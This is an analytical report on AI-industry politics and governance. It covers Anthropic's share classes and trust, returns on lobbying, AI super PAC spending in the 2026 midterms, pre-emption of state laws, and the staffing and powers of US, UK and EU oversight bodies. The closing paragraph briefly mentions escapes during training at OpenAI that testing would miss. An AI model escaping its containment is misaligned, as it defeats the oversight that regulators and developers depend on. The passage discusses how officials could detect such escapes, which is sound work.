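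Developers' own profits would become their main source of money if those investors are right. PitchBook calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if Anthropic had a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, four to six times the October run rate. If Anthropic then kept 19 percent of $400 billion in revenue as profit, it would make $76 billion a year, about what Nvidia made in the year to January 2025. A gross margin below 35 percent would have cut the fair value by 70 to 81 percent.

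Cheaper compute would also move profit towards developers. Anthropic is building its own dedicated data-centre capacity to replace expensive short-term capacity. Akimitsu found that upstream supply is concentrated because of where companies and countries have built capacity, not where minerals lie, so new chip-packaging plants and refineries could weaken suppliers' power over prices. But a developer that had signed long contracts at the old prices would gain less than a rival that had waited. And if rivals matched each new model sooner, most of the saving would go to customers.

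### Who decides how Anthropic spends it

Anthropic's owners and its controllers are largely different people. The company has five classes of shares, and three of them give no claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
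| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A vote on a few specified matters |

The single F share decides the general vote, which elects the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the share's rules. If most of the founders can't agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so ordinary shareholders would decide. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic can sell any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent.

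The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, and together the seven own about 9 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company but the same majority of the general vote. Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of its shares, worth some $70 billion, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Giving on that scale could shape research and public debate without any lobbying, and the money would come from the value of the shares, whatever the company's profits.

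The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders. Anthropic set it up so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company and could weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. Four of the five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They choose new trustees themselves and can renew their one-year terms without limit. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

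If Anthropic's managers decided to spend $200 million fighting a new safety law, public shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't stop the spending. Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the company, and Google, with 13.4 percent, would have no vote either. They would have some other leverage, because their cloud marketplaces and Microsoft's bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

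The trustees couldn't cancel the campaign themselves, because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But the trust could replace the directors it elects, and the new majority could order the managers to stop. The trust is therefore a strong check in a long dispute, but it is slow to stop a single decision, since the money might be spent before the board changed.

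The founders might then move against the trust. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That makes the employees, who have no say in ordinary elections, very important in the worst disputes. Many of them joined for the company's safety mission, and Anthropic warns investors that employees may leave if they think it has abandoned that mission. But many also own shares that a strict safety decision could make less valuable.

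Outsiders have found it hard to judge how secure the trust is. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. In October, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter and concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

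The structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to cut corners for profit, but it leaves control with seven founders and a handful of trustees, none of whom the public chose. Selling shares improved public oversight in one respect, because a listed company must publish its accounts every quarter. But Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which lets it skip some of the exchange's rules on independent directors.

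OpenAI also has a body with a public mission that controls a public benefit corporation, but state officials were directly involved in designing this structure. It depends on an agreement OpenAI reached with state attorneys general in October 2025. One critic told Fortune that if the structure makes OpenAI's shares hard to sell at a good price, it wouldn't be surprising if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. They could refuse such a request.

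## How much policy money can buy

Anthropic could easily afford a large political campaign, but it might not get much policy in return. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock noticed that companies and other interest groups gave politicians very little, considering that government decisions were worth billions of dollars to them. If money could buy those decisions, the groups should have been bidding up the price.

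*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, concludes that donors give mainly as a way of taking part in politics, and that few give as an investment. In the 2000 election, people and firms in the defence industry gave a little over $10 million to campaigns, while the government spent about $134 billion that year on military purchases. Most corporate committees gave legislators far less than the law allowed, so legal limits weren't holding them back. In about three-quarters of the results from some 40 earlier studies, contributions had no significant effect on votes in Congress, or had the opposite of the expected effect.

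Suppose a tax break is worth $100 million to a company, and every $1 million in contributions raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points. Each $1 million would bring an expected $5 million, so the company should keep giving. A company that stops at $1 million presumably thinks another million would raise the chance by less than one percentage point.

Other explanations are possible. If a law would help a whole industry, each company would like the others to pay to get it passed. A rich company may get its way without paying, because of the threat Zingales describes. Contributions may also buy access to policymakers rather than votes. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random subset that the people attending were donors. Those offices were three to four times as likely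 as the others to offer a meeting with a senior policymaker.

### What a dollar of lobbying returns

Companies spend more on lobbying than on political contributions. Lobbyists reported about $4.4 billion in federal lobbying spending in 2024. Estimates of the return on lobbying differ by a factor of nearly 100.

Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons matched companies' lobbying reports to their accounts in *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009). Companies that lobbied more in one year paid a lower tax rate the next. For the average company that lobbied, a 1 percent increase in spending was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. That can't hold for large increases, since a company could then eliminate most of its tax bill by raising its lobbying budget by half. Each extra dollar of lobbying was associated with $6 to $20 less tax. Lobbying may not have caused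 all of the saving, because a company that expects to claim a new tax break has a reason to hire lobbyists to protect it.

The highest estimate comes from Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, who studied a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. Companies that lobbied for it saved more than $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. But this law passed, and most lobbying campaigns fail, so a fair estimate has to include the failures.

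Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) covers the energy proposals before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Kang recorded what energy companies spent lobbying on them and estimated a model in which companies on both sides decide how much to spend. Lobbying had a very small effect on a proposal's chance of becoming law, but the proposals were so valuable that the average return was still over 130 percent, or about $2.30 back for each dollar. For example, if a company spent $1 million to raise the chance of a rule worth $460 million to it by half a percentage point, its expected gain would be $2.3 million.

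These estimates help fill in the return on lobbying, which Zingales's circle of money and political power leaves open. Suppose a company with $100 million in rent spends 1 percent of any rent it gets on lobbying. At Kang's estimated return, its rent would settle at about $102 million. At a return of $20 for each dollar, it would settle at $125 million. At $220, each round of lobbying would add more than twice as much rent as the last, and the rent would grow until something outside the circle stopped it. Only the last of these returns produces unchecked growth, and it came from one exceptional tax law. A company can't win the same tax holiday every year. A frontier developer might have more at stake than these companies did if a law would decide whether it could release its next model, but its opponents would have more at stake too.

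### Bigger companies, more lobbying

Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti studied whether market power leads companies to spend more on politics in *Political Power and Market Power*. They combined data on American mergers with lobbying reports and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They followed companies before and after mergers, and also compared companies with more and less exposure to mergers. Both methods showed large and lasting increases in lobbying after mergers, by the companies and by their trade associations. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. These findings support the first half of Zingales's circle, but they don't show that the extra lobbying worked, and frontier developers have grown mostly without merging.

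*Market Competition and Political Influence* (2022), by Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya, models a feedback loop between market power and political influence. A leading company pays a politician for protection from rivals, the protection widens its lead, and a wider lead gives it more to protect. The feedback has a limit in the model, because once one company becomes too dominant, its interests and the politician's diverge, roughly because a company that no rival threatens has little reason to keep paying. This doesn't necessarily help customers, since a politician who keeps a rivalry alive for the sake of the payments may choose worse policies than a neutral one would. The result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate where the limit lies for any real industry.

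Frontier developers initially spent little on lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, while Meta reported about $24 million. Within two years, a political network linked to OpenAI's president had raised more than 50 times OpenAI's 2024 lobbying spending.

### The crypto industry's example

The AI donors were following a plan that the cryptocurrency industry had already tried, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on political money. Under this plan, an industry gives large sums to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The super PAC then attacks a few prominent critics and supports friendly candidates in both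 parties.

In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million on races for 67 seats in Congress, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) by Molly White, a writer who tracks this spending. About $40.1 million of that went to the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and critic of the industry, lost his seat. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set the rules the industry wanted for stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for it.

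This is the best recent evidence that election money can buy policy, but it isn't conclusive. Donald Trump had promised the industry friendly treatment, and his party had won both houses of Congress. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so he might well have lost anyway.

The industry tried the plan on Brown again in 2026, when he ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million against him, but he won. He had a different opponent and the national mood had changed, and any effect of the spending was too small to overcome those changes.

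Fairshake, the largest crypto network, said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. A super PAC can raise its success rate by spending small sums on candidates who are already likely to win.

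The crypto industry still has plenty of money despite its political losses. Crypto groups spent a little over $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

### Two AI networks with different aims

The Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Other counts are lower because they measure spending rather than donations. White found that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races by 3 November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election filings for The Intercept, found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million of that in the primaries. Candidates and groups of every kind raised more than $16 billion for these elections,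 so the AI donations were about 1 percent of the total.

The donations were also small compared with what the donors might gain. Suppose a strict federal law would cut the value of Anthropic, which investors put at $1.5 trillion, by 2 percent, costing its shareholders $30 billion. A $180 million campaign against the law would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of passage by 0.6 percentage points. A developer couldn't tell from election results whether a campaign had done that, so it may reasonably keep spending after a bad election year.

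The example assumes the whole industry wants the same thing, but in 2026 it didn't. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Leading the Future denies it opposes regulation and says Congress should take the lead.

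Public First, which started some months later to counter it, wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that the money is not used for elections. That condition is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's money could pay for policy work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First's position may come from concern about safety, but it might also suit a leading developer. Dickinson argues that rules written for a specific technology tend to protect the companies already on top. Both motives would lead to the same donations, so no one can tell from the filings which is behind them.

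The two networks put most of their money into primaries, where there is some reason to expect it to sway voters. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and estimated that the average effect on voters' choices in American general elections was about zero. Most people in those elections already vote for their party. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, so advertising may have more influence on voters who know little about them.

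### The race against Alex Bores

The largest sum went to a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former engineer at the software company Palantir, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future set out to defeat him. Bores warned that the effort against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating the industry (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

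Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent money to support Bores. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks. Stan put the spending at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) reported a total of $27 million and The Information nearly $30 million, probably because other groups and donors had joined in. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million.

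Bores lost by about 5,000 votes. Leading the Future's advertisements could have decided the race by turning about 2,500 voters from Bores to the winner, Micah Lasher, at a cost of about $3,200 per voter. But Bores's side spent almost twice as much, and he might have finished further behind without that money. The larger sum didn't guarantee a win, but the result doesn't show how much either side's spending changed the vote.

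The campaign was less effective at changing policy than the result suggests. Leading the Future kept an author of a state AI law out of Congress, but it helped nominate Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

A campaign like this might still frighten legislators elsewhere, as Bores feared, but the effect would be hard to see because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. Early signs suggested the opposite of what he feared. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), candidates who wanted AI safety rules were far from silenced by the June primaries, and the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters.

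### How the other races ended

After June the networks became cautious. By late October they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated that 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats.

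The table lists the main contests in which AI money faced real competition, based on Stan's account and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores (Public First), over $8.1 million against him (Leading the Future) | Bores lost |
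| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary (Public First) | Marques won the primary and lost the seat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
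| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary (Leading the Future), then $612,000 against her (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout won the primary and lost the seat |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican (Public First) | Evans lost |

Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so the results in the table reflect the political climate more than the effect of the money. Public First succeeded in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and failed in Alabama, where it supported one. Overall, though, AI groups spent more to benefit Democrats ($50.2 million) than Republicans ($28.8 million).

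AI was part of the Republicans' trouble. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats in key races. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In his argument about capture, Stigler assumes that most people have too little at stake to organise, but people who live beside a data centre have a good deal at stake. That makes an AI company's support a liability for a candidate. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

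The money did better in races that attracted less attention. In *Election results*, White tracked $133.8 million that AI and crypto groups spent on the primaries for 88 seats and found that 72 percent went to the winning side. Many of those winners were favourites, so the groups were probably buying goodwill. In the general election, crypto groups spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats, too little to change a close race but enough for a new member of Congress to remember. Sledge suggested that AI groups may also have wanted goodwill, since a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation are sometimes as useful as members who can pass laws.

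Political scientists have found that blocking a policy change is easier than winning one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) tracked 98 policy issues. On most of them, policy was the same four years later, and the difference in resources between the two sides explained less than 5 percent of the variation in who won. A few friendly members of Congress could therefore help a developer hold off a strict federal law. They would help much less with Leading the Future's main goal, a national rulebook that overrides state laws, because Congress would have to pass it.

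### Influence through information

Officials need to understand AI to write rules for it, and companies can pay for much of what officials read. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

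Of the 17 experts, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which means deciding what gets discussed, as a way companies exert influence, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned capture of academic research, nine the management of information, seven the media, and seven the industry's high status among officials. Agenda-setting, which came up more often than lobbying, may let a company get what it wants without having to win a vote. These are the views of 17 experts, and they can't show how often any of these methods succeeds.

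Funding research is one way companies can use money to influence policy. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science professors at four leading universities, most of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The funding doesn't make the professors' work wrong, but questions no company wants to fund may get less study, leaving regulators without evidence on them.

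A better-documented route is the public comment. When an American agency proposes a rule, it must invite comments and consider them before it decides. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of the decision. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for it in AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, mass campaigns and very short comments. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

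Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than other groups did, though we would expect them to cite more if they were overwhelming agencies with evidence. At the same length, a university's comment had 2.4 times as many citations as a business's, a civil society group's 2.3 times and a government body's 2.2 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but when they did, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

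The study is careful, but it is a weak test of Wagner's idea. She worried about volume, and the study compares comments of equal length, which leaves out any advantage a company gets from writing longer ones. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave that work to them. The study also doesn't examine whether the comments changed the final rules. Earlier research on that question is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text, because agencies often mention a comment only to protect themselves in court.

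The low number of citations may even be a sign of strength, because a company that can meet officials in person has less need to persuade them through citations. Tran and colleagues point out that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

### The campaign against state AI laws

Leading the Future's main aim is a single national AI framework that would pre-empt, or override, state laws, so it may be possible to trace its spending to a particular result. American states have passed most of the country's AI laws. Companies want the national framework because, they argue, 50 sets of rules would slow them down and help China (Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

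Opponents of state AI laws came close to blocking them in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Not all AI developers had supported it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

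Leading the Future started the following month, so it can't have caused the House vote. It looks more like a response to losing in the Senate. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that told the attorney general to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from the states on the list. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, but an order like this can make states more hesitant to regulate. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating a weaker version, which cut the maximum fine for a first violation from the $10 million the legislature had approved to $1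 million. Companies had also lobbied against the stricter version, so the order was at most part of the reason it was weakened.

It is unclear how much credit the industry should get for the order. The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' early spending on the new administration produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. Altman, Meta, Amazon and Google had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. But the inaugural committee raised about $239 million from donors of all kinds, many of whom received no such order. The administration also had its own reasons. It opposed regulation in general, it saw AI as a race with China, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, was a technology investor who already agreed with the companies. Such appointments may be a more important form of influence than donations, but they make it hard to say whether the companies' money bought the policy.

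The industry's lobbying and access seem to have put pre-emption on the agenda and kept it there after two defeats in Congress. Without them, a president hostile to regulation might still have criticised state laws, but he probably would not have made pre-empting them a priority in his first year. There is much less evidence that campaign money changed any legislator's vote. The clearest vote on pre-emption went 99 to 1 against the industry, before its super PACs existed. By the November 2026 election, after more than a year of spending, Leading the Future was still asking for the national law.

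Meanwhile, states were using their powers, as in the lawsuits against OpenAI and California's order to Waymo. Republicans, who had supplied most of the support for pre-emption, lost control of Congress in November.

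## Whether public agencies can keep up with the companies

A company that fails to block a law can still get much of what it wanted if the agency in charge has too few staff to enforce it. Three public bodies do most of the official testing and supervision of frontier models, and each lacks something different. Britain's AI Security Institute has specialists and early access to models but cannot require companies to do anything. The European Union's AI Office has strong powers but a small staff. The American testing centre has very little money and has had no permanent head since July 2026.

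### Three agencies

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the head of the centre's parent agency was still running the centre in addition to the agency.

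The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The halt in publication may matter more than the changes of director, because an agency that can't compel developers to act can still embarrass them by publishing what it finds, and only by doing so.

Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Information reported that the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think a centre close to the president would get more attention and perhaps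 more money. There is no evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice a change while the centre publishes nothing.

In June a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew what the centre's work would cost. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. A developer might want a better federal examiner because it cares about safety, or because having one would strengthen the case for overriding state laws. Obernolte's draft AI framework, written with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine a federal examiner with an override of state laws.

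Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $89 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute tests leading models before their release, but only with the developers' agreement. In 2025, Britain had no law like the EU's AI Act for the institute to enforce, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

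The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI law since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, ask for source code, and order a company to fix a model or take it off the European market (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

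| Agency | Money | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | None of its own |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None of its own |
| AI Office (EU) | €46.5 million, by a 2025 count | Demand documents, test models, order withdrawal, fine |

The fines are weaker against fast-growing companies because the law bases them on turnover in the preceding financial year. Suppose a developer took in $5 billion last year and takes in $60 billion this year. The largest possible fine would be 3 percent of last year's revenue, or $150 million, which is less than one day of the developer's current revenue. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, which grows more slowly. An order to withdraw a model avoids this weakness because the company's loss grows with its sales.

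The AI Office had about 85 staff in December 2024, when Voss (2024) called it massively understaffed in *Getting serious about AI rules*. By July 2026 it had grown about 70 percent, to 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in one year.

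The EU may get more staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 extra people who would begin monitoring companies, but Soares reported that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The figures of 200 and 160 are informed guesses, much like Obernolte's $100 million.

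The office also needs political backing to use its powers. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google in a separate competition case, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. A small staff can order a company to withdraw a model, but the order will work only if European governments support it when Washington retaliates.

### Ten million dollars against seventeen billion

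Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that pace, it takes in as much as CAISI's annual allocation every 78 minutes and as much as the British institute's annual budget in about half a day.

These figures exaggerate the company's advantage in some ways. Anthropic spent 58 percent of that quarter's revenue on compute and infrastructure, and most of the rest also went on running the business. An agency only has to match, or at least check, the developer's work on questions that concern the public, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and checking an answer usually costs less than finding it. Agencies also get help from elsewhere in government that their budgets don't include. The AI Office can draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency and a panel of 60 independent scientists, and the British institute's computers come from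 another programme.

The comparison also overstates the agency's capacity, because the agency has to examine every developer, while each developer deals with only one or two examiners. If a specialist costs CAISI $250,000 a year, including a pension, an office and some computing, $10 million pays for 40 specialists, or fewer than seven for each of six companies. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for 400, or about 67 for each.

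In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. That year the bank lost about $6 billion on trades that its examiners had not understood in time. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of its regular reports to one of its supervisors. Even a large team of on-site examiners with legal authority can miss a serious problem if they rely on the company to tell them where to look.

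### The contest for experts

Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay very little tax. Technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each when Google bought the company in 2014, and that top engineers were earning more than $700,000 by 2023. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) uses Meta's reported offer to a single researcher as its extreme case. Press reports in 2025 put the offer at $250 million over four years, an average of $62.5 million a year, which is about six times CAISI's allocation.

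Few agencies could match even ordinary pay in the industry. If CAISSI paid its specialists $1 million each, it could hire ten and would have nothing left for computers. But the British institute has recruited much faster than the AI Office without paying what developers pay, which suggests that hiring rules matter a good deal. The institute adds a technical talent allowance to normal salaries and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. The AI Office must hire EU citizens, tries to balance their nationalities, and takes several months to hire, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate of Oxford about 19 months later.

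People also join agencies for reasons other than pay. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become the British institute's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking that he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed good research needed a developer's access and scale. He later called this "a bad take". The institute also offers researchers freedom from product deadlines and the chance to publish, which companies increasingly can't offer.

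The agencies hire from a small pool that includes AI companies and other governments. Jade Leung, whom the government made the institute's vice-chair in September, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and an early member of the EU's safety unit came from Google. Transformer counted at least two people who left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025, and at least one who had gone the other way. Moves between governments leave the public side as a whole no better staffed. The institute also has to keep replacing senior people, and now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

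### What the revolving door does

Dickinson thinks agencies lack inside knowledge of firms, which an official who has worked at a developer brings. The worry is that such an official may owe something to a past employer or hope to gain something from a future one.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen measured the value of government connections by following American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyists brought in fell by 24 percent immediately and stayed lower for years, although they knew as much about policy as before. The fall was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on a powerful committee. About a quarter of these lobbyists' earning power therefore came from knowing one particular person. The rest may have come from expertise or from knowing other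 people.

That study covers Congress, where lobbyists sell access to legislators. Patent examiners are more like the officials who might one day approve AI models, because they judge technical work one application at a time. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that American examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that other inventors cited these patents less often.

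There is also evidence against the idea that regulators go easy on companies in the hope of a private job. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined private law firms had on the whole been tougher in their cases than those who stayed, probably because winning hard cases was the best way to show their skill. The researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers who went on to defend companies against the commission.

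The two results are consistent if officials try to show future employers the qualities those employers want. A developer hiring a safety tester probably wants somebody good at finding flaws, so a government tester who hopes to be hired should be more thorough. An official who decides whether a model may go on sale is more like the patent examiner, because future employers also value a reputation for being easy to deal with. On this reasoning, the risk is lowest at agencies that only test, such as the British institute, and higher at the AI Office now that it can fine companies and ban their models.

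A common remedy is to bar officials from joining a company they supervised until some time has passed. This is expensive for people who could work in AI. Suppose an engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a developer spends four years at an agency for $100,000 a year, giving up $3.6 million. If a two-year ban then keeps the engineer in a $200,000 job, the loss rises by $1.6 million, or 44 percent. Some of the best candidates would decline. A narrower rule that stopped officials from working on a company's file while negotiating a job there would cost recruits much less and would address the conduct that Tabakovic and Wollmann found.

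### What officials can't see

An examiner who subscribes to the public product learns how it behaves with its safeguards working. Testing a model before release gives the agency time to warn the developer, and testing a version without safeguards shows what a criminal could do after bypassing them. None of these tests would have revealed the escapes during training at OpenAI. To find those, officials need logs, interviews and some idea of what to ask for.

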